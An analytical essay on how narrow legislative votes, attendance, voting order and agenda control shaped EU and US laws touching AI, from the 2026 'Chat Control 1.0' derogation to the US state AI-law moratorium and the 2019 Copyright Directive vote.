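The law that survived in July is a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications. It allows but does not require webmail and messaging companies to search their users' messages for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. It is not an AI law. Critics call it "Chat Control 1.0" to distinguish it from the permanent law that the EU institutions are still negotiating.

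The text that MEPs adopted, printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), describes two kinds of scanning tool, one of which uses AI. Hashing compares an image or video with digital signatures of abuse material that specialists have already verified. Classifiers and other AI tools look for suspicious patterns in text or in traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. Hashing can't detect material that nobody has catalogued, so finding new material requires a classifier.

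The law requires a person to confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown material before the company reports it. It allows text scanners to detect patterns that point to abuse, such as a large age difference between the people writing, but not to work out what a conversation is about. Companies must keep errors as low as possible and publish their false-positive rates.

The EU first adopted the exception in 2021 and in 2024 extended it until 3 April 2026. On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it for two more years.

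### The votes of March 2026

On 2 March, Parliament's civil liberties committee rejected even a shorter, one-year extension drafted by its rapporteur, Birgit Sippel of the S&D, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Civil Liberties finally rejects Birgit Sippel’s proposal*.

The plenary was more willing to extend the derogation. On 11 March a motion to reject the proposal failed by 172 votes to 435, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. MEPs then backed an extension to August 2027 by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions. Under the text they backed, companies could look only for abuse material that was already known or that somebody had flagged, and only in the messages of people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a link to abuse, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse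 online*. They could not scan traffic data or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

Talks with the Council broke down on 16 March. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) gives the critics' account, in which governments offered some flexibility on the length of the extension but none on Parliament's safeguards. heise online's *Chat control* suggests this was because governments feared that any concession would set a precedent for the permanent law.

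Parliament's staff had put a final vote on the agenda for 26 March in case the talks succeeded. The EPP used that slot to propose an amendment that would have aligned Parliament's position with the Council's if MEPs had also dropped their earlier restrictions. The day before the vote, four commissioners wrote to MEPs in support of extending the existing rules. Other groups proposed the restrictions again, and Parliament rejected the whole proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*). The exception lapsed on 3 April.

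Absence didn't decide that vote. The extension lost by 83 votes and just under 90 members were absent, so nearly all of them would have had to support it to reverse the result. The default also favoured opponents, because the exception would expire unless Parliament and the Council agreed to renew it.

### How the proposal came back

Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw its proposal. A rejection at first reading does not end a proposal, because the Council can still send Parliament its own text for a second reading, but most people in Brussels assumed this one was finished.

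Roberta Metsola, Parliament's President and an EPP member, gave Parliament's address to EU leaders on 18 June. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), she stressed the need to advance the temporary law and explore a deal at second reading. EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) accuses her of inviting governments to ignore the position of the Parliament she represents. The Council adopted its text on 2 July, with substantially the same rules as the lapsed law.

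The EPP then asked for an urgency procedure, which let the plenary vote within days without sending the text back to the civil liberties committee. MEPs agreed on 7 July by 331 votes to 304, with 11 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* lists 73 members who didn't vote, including 15 of The Left's 45. If all 73 had voted, 50 would have had to oppose urgency to produce a tie. If they had split like the rest of their groups, urgency would still have passed by about a dozen votes.

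Without it, Parliament would have had until at least early October. The committee could have prepared amendments, and opponents would have had the summer to look for votes.

### Falling short on 9 July

Sources disagree about how many votes opponents needed two days later. Breyer (2026), in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, gives 361, which would be right for a full chamber of 720. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) correctly gives 360, because one seat was vacant and a majority of 719 members is 360. The threshold depends on the number of members in office, including those absent, so a vacancy can lower it.

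MEPs voted first on rejecting the Council's text, then on amendments, and finally on rejecting the text as amended. The last column of the table shows how many members would have had to take part for each motion to reach 360 votes with the same share of support.

| Motion | For | Against | Short of 360 by | Participants needed at the same split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 46 | 696 |
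| Scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | 38 | about 680 |
| No scanning for unknown material | 345 | 237 | 15 | about 625 |
| No scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | 14 | about 630 |
| Amendment 29, to the article on the law's start and end dates | 353 | 254 | 7 | 627 |
| Reject the amended text | 276 | 286 | 84 | more than 719 |

Five of these motions failed despite having more votes for than against. Slightly more members voted to reject the law in July (314) than in March (311), but the March vote blocked the extension because it needed only a simple majority.

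With 17 abstentions, 607 members took part in the vote to reject the Council's text. Opponents of the law needed 360 of them, or 59%, but got 52%.

### Whether the absentees would have changed the result

In that vote, 112 members did not take part. Opponents needed 46 of them, or 41%, to pass the motion to reject. If the absentees had split like the members present, about 58 would have voted to reject, and the motion would have passed with roughly 372 votes.

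Absentees don't always resemble the members who turn up, so the table breaks them down by political group. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* provides the closest available count, with 105 non-voters on Amendment 29, later the same day. The urgency vote roughly indicates each group's view, since members who opposed the law had good reason to oppose rushing it. The table multiplies each group's non-voters by the share of its participating members who had voted against urgency.

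| Political group | Non-voters on Amendment 29 | Opposed urgency | Expected votes to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 19 | 1% | 0.1 |
| S&D | 24 | 31% | 7.5 |
| Patriots for Europe | 16 | 50% | 8.0 |
| ECR | 18 | 73% | 13.2 |
| Renew Europe | 9 | 62% | 5.6 |
| Greens/EFA | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| The Left | 10 | 97% | 9.7 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Non-attached members | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
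| Total | 105 | | 53.1 |

That would bring the vote to reject to about 367, which would still be enough. The estimate is probably a little low, because the same method predicts 294 votes to reject among the members who were present, 20 fewer than they cast. The non-voters' nationality also suggests that it is low. Italy had 23 of the 105 non-voters, and 43 of the 63 Italian members who voted on urgency had opposed it.

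The estimate is most sensitive to the S&D, which was divided. If all 24 of its absentees had supported the law, the total would drop to almost exactly 360. Some of them may have stayed away on purpose. The group's non-voters rose from 11 on the urgency vote to 24 on Amendment 29, and Font found that members with conflicting loyalties often prefer not to vote. Members who stayed away for that reason would not necessarily have voted to reject if they had attended.

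So full attendance would probably have defeated the law, but it never happens, and even 696 participants would be 97% of the chamber. On 7 July, when more members were in Strasbourg, 646 voted. If the 39 extra participants had all come back on 9 July and voted to reject, the motion would still have failed, with 353 votes.

Participation in the vote to reject the law was 84%, about normal for this Parliament, so the vote would have fallen short of the threshold on almost any ordinary day. EDRi nevertheless puts much of the blame on the date, because many MEPs skip the last sitting before the summer break.

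The date may have mattered more for the ban on scanning for grooming. It got 346 votes, 14 short of the threshold (15 according to EDRi, which assumes a threshold of 361). About 110 members didn't vote, so support from one in eight of them would have been enough. The Greens, The Left, Europe of Sovereign Nations and the non-attached members alone had 19 non-voters on Amendment 29, and almost everyone else in those groups had opposed urgency.

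An ordinary improvement in attendance could have been enough. If 646 members had voted and had divided as those present did, the ban would have received about 368 votes. But many of the extra members would have come from the EPP and the S&D, which were less sympathetic to it. If groups divided over grooming as they did over Amendment 29, attendance at the 7 July level would have added about 14 votes, which was the shortfall.

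The vote on banning scans for unknown material was almost as close. Together, the two bans would have stopped companies from using classifiers to look for grooming or new abuse images, and left them mainly with matching known images. These were the most important votes of the day for AI, and ordinary variation in attendance could have changed both results.

Passing the limits would not have settled the law's content, because the Council had refused similar ones in March and could have refused again. In that case, the two institutions would have gone to conciliation. The exception would have remained lapsed in the meantime, putting pressure on both sides.

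### The encryption amendment

One restriction did reach 360 votes. Parliament excluded communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Breyer calls this symbolic because companies don't scan encrypted messages anyway. EDRi considers it an important success because it also rules out client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks a message before it is encrypted.

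The French government evidently thought the exclusion could have practical effects. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), it expressed "serious concern" about the very broad wording but accepted the text so that reporting could resume without delay.

After MEPs added the exclusion, a second motion to reject the law failed by 276 votes to 286, with 30 abstentions, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. Some opponents may have given up or left after losing earlier votes, but the result still weakens the complaint that Parliament passed a law most voting members opposed. More voting members opposed the Council's version than supported it, but that was no longer true of the amended version they sent back.

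The Council could have taken three months to respond. It approved the amendments on 23 July, with every government except Hungary in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that governments noted that accepting the exclusion in a temporary law did not commit them to it in the permanent one. The EU published Regulation 2026/1881 on 28 July. It has applied since 31 July and expires on 3 April 2028.

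### The arguments over a legal gap

The Commission mainly argued that voluntary scanning should continue without interruption until the permanent law was ready. Once the exception had lapsed, companies that kept scanning risked breaking EU privacy law. Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, also warned about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

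The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* claims that as many as 55,000 reports of abuse went missing every day. It adds that platforms' voluntary searches had historically produced up to 99% of reports and triggered four out of five criminal investigations. At that rate, more than six million reports would have been lost by the end of July. That figure is a maximum, and a report is not a confirmed crime. The number of children identified through scanning, which the new law requires governments to publish, would be a better measure of the gap's effect.

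Opponents objected mainly to scanning the messages of people who are not under suspicion. EDRi argues that this is disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also points out that the exception doesn't itself give companies a legal basis for scanning under general data-protection law. The regulation's preamble confirms this, so the regulation may provide less certainty than its supporters suggest.

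Many MEPs who wanted tighter limits accepted the child-protection argument. Sippel supported a temporary exception but wanted one that would "withstand judicial scrutiny". The version 458 members backed in March would also have closed the legal gap if governments had accepted it. The harder disagreement was over classifiers. Scanning only for known images protects more people's privacy, but it can miss a new image of a child who is still being abused.

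The two sides also disagree about who is to blame for the gap. EDRi faults the Commission for proposing the extension less than four months before the deadline, and the Council for refusing to compromise. The EPP complained that Parliament had let a working system lapse. They can both be partly right, since an earlier proposal would have left more time to negotiate and the EPP's version would have avoided the gap.

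### What the threshold could mean for AI laws

No AI law has yet faced a contested second reading in Parliament, but the rule could have changed one of the best-known AI votes. In June 2023, 335 MEPs voted to uphold the full ban on live facial recognition. If governments had sent Parliament a second-reading text that allowed police exceptions to the ban, removing them would have required an absolute majority of the 705 seats, which was 353 votes, 18 more than the full ban received.

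The possibility of a second reading also affects trilogue talks. If they fail, Parliament may need an absolute majority for every change, which at normal attendance takes the support of about 425 members. Parliament's negotiators can credibly insist on a safeguard with that much support, as the encryption vote showed. Their position is weaker when a safeguard has only a narrow majority, particularly if governments would rather have their own text than no law.

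## Bundled bills, the order of votes and voting mistakes

MEPs who wanted limits on message scanning could vote on each limit separately, but House members who disliked the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 could vote against it only by opposing the whole budget bill, including its tax cuts. When leaders can combine measures like this, their choice of what to put to a vote can matter more than how many members attend or rebel.

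### How the order of votes can choose the winner

Suppose the European Parliament is considering a public register of AI systems. It could create a register that covers only companies, create one that covers companies and the police, or create no register. The 720 members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | Companies and police | Companies only | No register |
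| 230 | Companies only | No register | Companies and police |
| 230 | No register | Companies and police | Companies only |

The members in the bottom row oppose any register, but think that if companies have to register their systems, the police should too.

In a straight vote, "companies and police" beats "companies only" by 490 to 230, and "companies only" beats "no register" by the same score. But "no register" beats "companies and police" by 460 to 260. Political scientists call this a cycle. Every option loses to one of the others, so the order of the votes decides the result.

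| First vote | Winner | Option left for the second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and police, or companies only | Companies and police | No register | No register |
| Companies only, or no register | Companies only | Companies and police | Companies and police |
| Companies and police, or no register | No register | Companies only | Companies only |

The option held back until the last vote wins each time. Under the European Parliament's rules, members vote on amendments first and then on the whole proposal. If the proposed register covered only companies and a member moved to add the police, the amendment would pass and the register would then fail. The 260 members who most want a register could save it by voting against the amendment, even though they like it, but they would have to recognize the risk before that vote and explain their choice to their supporters.

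Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. Suppose policies differ in at least two ways, such as how strict a rule is and whom it covers, and members prefer policies close to their own ideal. Unless members' views balance almost perfectly, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Someone with full control of the agenda could therefore get any policy they wanted.

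That control has to be complete, though. In McKelvey's model, only the agenda-setter proposes options and can keep adding new ones, and members never look ahead. Real voting cycles also seem to be rare. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the best-known historical examples and rejected nearly all of them.

In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described a more ordinary kind of power, that of an agenda-setter who makes one proposal, which voters must accept or reject as it stands. Suppose the member in the middle of a chamber wants a four-year moratorium on state AI laws, and there will be none if the proposal fails. That member prefers anything shorter than eight years to nothing, so a leader who wants ten years can get almost eight. If the law already contained a three-year moratorium, the leader could get no more than five. If members could amend the proposal,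 they would cut it to four.

The worse the alternative to a bill, the more an agenda-setter can get members to accept in it. Most Republicans thought it would be terrible if the 2025 budget bill failed, because taxes would have risen at the end of the year. Leaders could therefore add an AI provision that many of their members would not have supported as a separate bill.

### How the moratorium got through the House

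Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ten-year moratorium into their part of the budget bill in May 2025. Before the floor vote, leaders added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to the news service of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to get the moratorium removed, but the Rules Committee blocked her. If the House had voted on removing it with the same members present as for the vote on the bill, Rivas would have needed all 212 Democrats and four Republicans. Small groups of Republicans defeated their leaders on several other questions that year, so she might have found four. Leaders avoided that risk by preventing a vote.

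Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, would probably have been one of the four. On 3 June, 12 days after voting for the bill, she wrote that she had not known about the moratorium and "would have voted NO" if she had. She added that she would oppose the bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it, NOTUS reported.

Her explanation is believable. Leaders finished the 1,037-page bill at 10:40 p.m. and the House passed it about eight hours later, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). Mike Flood of Nebraska said he had also missed a clause, one limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt. But Democrats objected to the moratorium repeatedly during the debate, and an Energy and Commerce subcommittee had discussed it at a hearing the day before the vote.

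If Greene had voted no, the bill would have lost 214–215 instead of winning 215–214, but leaders could probably still have won by waiting for the two absent Republicans. She could have had more influence by objecting a week earlier, when leaders were still trading concessions for votes.

### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

In the Senate, the moratorium faced a different test, the Byrd rule, which bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if their budget effects are merely incidental to their policy aims. Any senator can object to such a provision, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

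A direct ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test because it has little to do with the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states would have to pause their AI rules to qualify for additional funding from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband in places without good internet access. The parliamentarian accepted this approach, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

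Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that later wording still put the whole $42 billion programme at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Inside Privacy describes the condition as applying only to new money.

The rewrite kept the moratorium in a bill that needed only a simple majority, but it also gave senators another reason to oppose the moratorium. Axios reported that some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and a senator with no strong opinion about AI might well care about rural broadband.

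Reconciliation had another disadvantage for Cruz. Once debate time runs out, senators can offer amendment after amendment in a long session known as a "vote-a-rama". The House Rules Committee had kept Rivas's amendment off the floor, but the Senate majority leader cannot easily do the same to a popular amendment. Opponents of the moratorium would therefore get a separate vote on it and needed only a simple majority to win.

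### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, and she worried about child safety online. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that kept the broadband condition but cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses.

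The exemptions were narrower than they looked. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise would still have barred states from imposing certain burdens on the use of AI, and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned this would lead to a flood of lawsuits. Blackburn dropped the deal less than 24 hours after making it and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* quotes her as saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

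The Senate adopted that amendment early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not seek re-election, voted no.

### Why 99 senators voted to remove it

The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, as did Bernie Moreno and Mike Rounds, two Republicans who had told NOTUS in early June that they supported it. Once the deal had collapsed, a senator who voted to keep the moratorium would have gained nothing and given opponents at home something to campaign on.

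Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, according to Axios, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. A voice vote would still have removed the moratorium, but there would have been no 99–1 tally to cite as a measure of its unpopularity.

A better estimate starts from the positions senators took before the deal collapsed. Andrews counts four Republicans, including Blackburn, who vocally opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they had just enough votes to remove it, 51. On that count Blackburn was pivotal, because if she had stuck to her compromise while the other three still opposed the moratorium, the amendment to remove it would have failed on a 50–50 tie.

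That count could easily be off by a vote or two. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, and if she was not already among the four, opponents had 51 votes without Blackburn. Other Republicans might have objected quietly. But the compromise might also have won over an early opponent, especially since, according to Cruz, President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

T_W, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the five-year version could have passed narrowly in some circumstances, but gives too much weight to the 99 votes as evidence against that view.

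The moratorium might well have failed even with Blackburn's support. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Senate then passed the budget bill only because Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie, so any one of the 50 Republicans who voted for it could have made their vote conditional on removing the moratorium.

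The bill also had to go back to the House, where it passed by 218 votes to 214. If it had still included the moratorium and Greene had kept her promise, the result would have been 217 to 215. One more Republican defector would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. Greene was not the only House Republican to object, but leaders were good at winning back members who had threatened to vote no, and few Republicans would have wanted to tell voters they had let taxes rise because of an AI provision.

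By late June, the ten-year version probably had no chance of passing, whatever Blackburn did next. The five-year version had a real chance of passing the Senate by about one vote, and a somewhat smaller chance of becoming law. Its defeat was therefore less certain than the 99–1 vote suggests.

Blackburn's reversal was also fairly predictable. At a Senate hearing in May, she had said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things", and she gave almost the same reason for abandoning the deal six weeks later. Given that position, her earlier agreement to the deal was more surprising. State officials and campaigners had also spent weeks arguing against the moratorium, so it makes little sense to treat her reversal and the wider opposition as competing explanations for its defeat.

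Anyone who took 99–1 as proof that the idea was dead would have been surprised by how soon its supporters tried again.

### Split votes, voting order and secret ballots

In the European Parliament, members can often vote on one part of a text separately from the rest. A political group or 36 members can request a split vote if the text contains separate points, normally by the evening before the vote. The President decides whether to allow it. In April 2026, for example, MEPs voted separately on three parts of a single paragraph in a report about the rule of law, according to the list on HowTheyVote.eu.

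A split vote helps members who like most of a text but dislike one clause. It can also break up a bargain. If one group accepted a clause on police powers in return for a clause on company fines, another group can ask for separate votes and try to defeat only one of them. A forecast of the final vote on an AI law with several hundred provisions is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen to any particular clause.

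When several amendments to the same passage conflict, the one furthest from the original text is normally voted on first, and if it passes, the milder ones lapse. Members who want a mild change can usually vote down the extreme one and wait for theirs. But they may have to vote on the extreme one without knowing whether the mild one has enough support.

Groups can also affect the result by changing when a vote happens. The European Parliament's 2024 rules let a group, 36 members, the President, a committee, the Commission or the Council request an urgent procedure. The EPP used this procedure in July 2026 to get the message-scanning law to a vote before the summer break.

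None of this helps much once Parliament's negotiators have struck a deal in trilogue. Parliament normally votes on the agreed text first, as it did with the AI omnibus, and if that text passes, the other amendments lapse. The negotiators are then much like the agenda-setters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, except that Parliament can vote to take the other amendments first.

Parliament uses secret ballots mainly for appointments. Whips cannot check how members voted, so members can defect without punishment, and nobody can work out afterwards which absences or rebellions mattered. Ursula von der Leyen became Commission President in July 2019 with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. She had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, and her Commission published the draft AI Act in 2021. Another president would probably also have proposed something on AI, but it might have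 come later or covered less.

### The copyright vote of March 2019

The best-known European vote on the order of voting concerned the Copyright Directive, an EU law that updated copyright for the internet. In July 2018, members refused to let negotiations start on the committee's text. They approved a revised negotiating mandate that September, and the trilogue deal came to the plenary on 26 March 2019.

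Most of the controversy was about two articles. Article 13, which became Article 17 in the final version, made large sites such as YouTube liable for copyrighted material their users uploaded unless the sites made "best efforts" to license it or keep it off. Critics said this would force platforms to install automatic upload filters. Article 11 gave press publishers the right to charge for reuse of more than very short extracts from their articles.

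Opponents had tabled several amendments to delete Article 13, including one backed by 72 members from various groups, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on copyright reform threatened in European Parliament*. Parliament would not vote on these if it passed the trilogue deal first, so Evelyn Regner, an Austrian member of the S&D, asked it to vote on all the amendments before the deal.

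Parliament rejected her request by 317 votes to 312, then adopted the directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions. The vote on whether to consider amendments took only seconds, according to *Fateful Day* (2019), published by leistungsschutzrecht.info, a campaign site that opposed the reform.

Within a day, 13 members said they had voted the wrong way on Regner's request. Ten had meant to vote yes but voted no, two had made the opposite mistake, and one had meant to abstain, according to The Week's *Thirteen European Parliament members accidentally voted the wrong way*. The table applies those corrections.

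| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | 312 | 317 |
| Ten members switch from no to yes | 322 | 307 |
| Two members switch from yes to no | 320 | 309 |
| One member abstains, having voted yes | 319 | 309 |
| Or one member abstains, having voted no | 320 | 308 |

Regner's request would have passed by ten or 12 votes. *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote*, from CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, gives a different corrected count of 319 to 314. That count cannot be right if these were the only corrections, because it includes four more votes than members cast for and against. Wikimedia, which had campaigned against the two articles, says 18 members had changed their recorded votes by the end of the week. The corrected record still showed a majority for considering amendments, according to its policy report.

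The Sweden Democrats, who had won two seats in 2014, said they had pressed the wrong button and that the result should have been "314–315", Packt Hub reported. Switching two votes from no to yes would have produced 314 for and 315 against, so the request would still have failed by one vote, and changing the result would have taken three switches.

### Why so many members made the same mistake

If members press the wrong button at random, their errors should partly cancel out. About 2% of those who voted for or against Regner's request later corrected their votes. At that error rate, random mistakes would typically shift the margin by about seven votes in either direction, enough to reverse a five-vote result. But of the first 13 corrections, ten came from members who had meant to vote yes and only two from members who had meant to vote no.

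The likely reason is that Regner's request changed what opponents of the directive had to do. They had come prepared to vote no on the trilogue deal, and any who thought the first vote was on the deal itself would have pressed no and so helped to block the amendments they wanted. Members usually follow their group's voting list, which may not have included a late oral request. One member's office told The Verge that the request had been confusing.

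The European Parliament's current rules give members little chance to clear up such confusion. Under Rule 194, once the President has declared a vote open, nobody else may speak until it closes. A member who realises too late what the question was can only correct the record.

On 27 March, Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech EPP member, asked Parliament to repeat the vote because colleagues had been misled. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, the vice-president chairing the session, replied that corrections never change a result but promised to pass on the request, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2019). Parliament did not vote again. It normally updates corrections online for up to two weeks, then publishes a final list in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Parliament's *Corrections to votes and voting intentions* (2019).

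Letting corrections change the result would be worse than the current rule, even though the rule seems harsh when an honest mistake decides a vote. No close result would be final for two weeks, and lobbyists would spend that time persuading members to claim they had pressed the wrong button. Members could also use a correction to escape blame for an unpopular vote.

Some of the 2019 corrections may have been of that kind. The directive had drawn large protests in Germany and elsewhere, European elections were two months away, and The Verge reported doubts about whether every correction was honest. But Regner's request would have passed if only five or six of the ten members had really meant to vote yes, even if the other three corrections were all genuine.

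In Congress, too, members cannot reverse a result by correcting their votes afterwards. House members can change an electronic vote while voting is open, but after that they can only explain in the Congressional Record how they meant to vote. Senators can change a recorded vote later if nobody objects and the result stays the same.

Absences could also have affected the result. Parliament then had 751 seats, and 658 members took part in the final vote on the directive, so about 90 probably missed the vote on Regner's request. If all of them had voted, with each equally likely to take either side, the request would have had between a one-in-four and a one-in-three chance of passing.

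### Whether Article 13 would have gone

Regner's request was only about the order of voting. Communia, a group that campaigns for the public domain, writes in *The new Copyright Directive is a lost opportunity for Europe* (2019) that a yes vote "would have opened the door" to removing Article 13 while keeping the rest of the directive. Opponents of the article would still have had to win a vote to delete it.

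Deleting Article 13 would have been hard but possible. Even if all 274 members who opposed the final directive and all 36 who abstained had voted to delete the article, they would still have needed 20 of the 348 who supported the directive. Some of those 348 probably disliked the article but wanted the rest of the law, and they never had to choose between the directive with and without it. But some members who backed Regner's request may simply have thought that Parliament should vote on the amendments before the deal.

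Deleting Article 13 would also have reopened the agreement with the Council. Governments could have accepted the shorter directive, or insisted on the article and left the dispute to the Parliament elected in May. France strongly supported the article, so a quick agreement without it was unlikely. The mistakes probably decided the vote on Regner's request, but their effect on copyright law is much less certain.

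The directive also contained an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which drew far less attention in the final debate. It allows companies to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the copyright holder has not opted out. AI developers now rely on the exception to train models in the EU, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the opt-outs.

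The amendments to Articles 11 and 13 would not have changed that exception. The Eurosceptic EFDD group's amendment to reject the whole directive would have removed it, and a long dispute with the Council over Article 13 would have delayed it. Hardly anyone was thinking about chatbots in March 2019, but members who voted on upload filters were also voting on whether AI companies would soon have a clearer legal basis for using copyrighted work.

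## What happens to a narrow result afterwards

A floor vote is rarely the last decision about a law. Negotiators can trade away what members voted for, and the losing side can introduce another bill. Some close results are therefore undone within months, while others last for decades because people stop paying attention to them.

### The facial-recognition ban in trilogue

The full ban on live facial recognition that the European Parliament upheld in June 2023 lasted six months. Governments had agreed in December 2022 to seek exceptions for the police, and Parliament's negotiators accepted a version of them in the last trilogue of 6 to 8 December 2023.

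| Police use | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: finding victims and missing people | Victims of crime and missing children | Banned | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and all missing people |
| Live: preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Live: finding suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Banned | 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
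| Searching recorded footage for a suspect | Allowed, under the rules for high-risk systems | Only with a court's permission and for a serious crime | With permission from a court or other authority, which police can request up to 48 hours later |

Under the final Act, police need permission from a court or an independent authority before they use live recognition. In an emergency they can start first and ask within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

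The EPP therefore got most of the exceptions it had failed to win in June. Parliament also kept two bans it had added to the Commission's proposal, one on emotion recognition at work and in schools and the other on building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. The Act's list of offences is also half as long as the Commission's. Outsiders can't easily tell which concessions were traded for which.

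If the EPP had won in June, Parliament would have entered the talks agreeing with governments on exceptions for the police, and would have had less to trade. The exceptions might then have been wider, or one of the other bans might have been dropped. The vote did have an effect, but a small one for what looked like a choice between a ban and no ban. The Council's position, public since 2022, was a much better guide to the final law than Parliament's vote.

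The dispute has since moved to national parliaments. Police can use live recognition only in countries that pass a law allowing it, and each country can set stricter limits than the Act does. Where a parliament passes no such law, police still face something close to the full ban.

Parliament kept more of what it wanted in July 2026, when the Council accepted its exclusion of encrypted messages within two weeks. Governments needed the message-scanning law back in force quickly and gave up little by accepting the exclusion. They had no such reason to give way on facial recognition.

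### Proposals that end without a vote

Sometimes no law follows a close vote. In October 2017 Parliament backed a negotiating mandate for the ePrivacy Regulation by 318 votes to 280. If 19 supporters had switched sides, the mandate would have failed on a tie. The regulation would have replaced the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's existing law on confidential communications. Governments took until 2021 to agree on their own position, the talks produced no agreement, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Because the directive is still in force, companies that scan messages need an exception from it.

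The Commission announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on the same day. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems, who often cannot show what went wrong inside the system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the company could disprove it.

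The plenary never voted on the directive, so whips could not have saved it by getting more members to attend. Axel Voss, its rapporteur and a German EPP member, wanted to continue, but the Commission saw no prospect of an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice had confirmed in 2015 that the Commission can withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it, as long as it gives reasons.

Some of its purpose survives in the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for being rejected by a hiring system because of their ethnicity.

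Anyone who studies only roll calls will miss both withdrawals. They will also miss how often federal preemption of state AI laws has come up in the US since July 2025, because it has not reached another recorded vote.

### Preemption after July 2025

The Senate's 99–1 vote took the state-law moratorium out of the budget bill, but its supporters could try again. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill that Congress cannot easily let fail. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that President Trump supported the plan. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill".

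MacKenzie, writing for a group that opposes preemption, points out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in the defence bill it passed. Leaders would have had to add it during the final House-Senate talks, and they had published no text. On 1 December, Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that leaders would not let the dispute stop the defence bill from passing. Scalise conceded the next day that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

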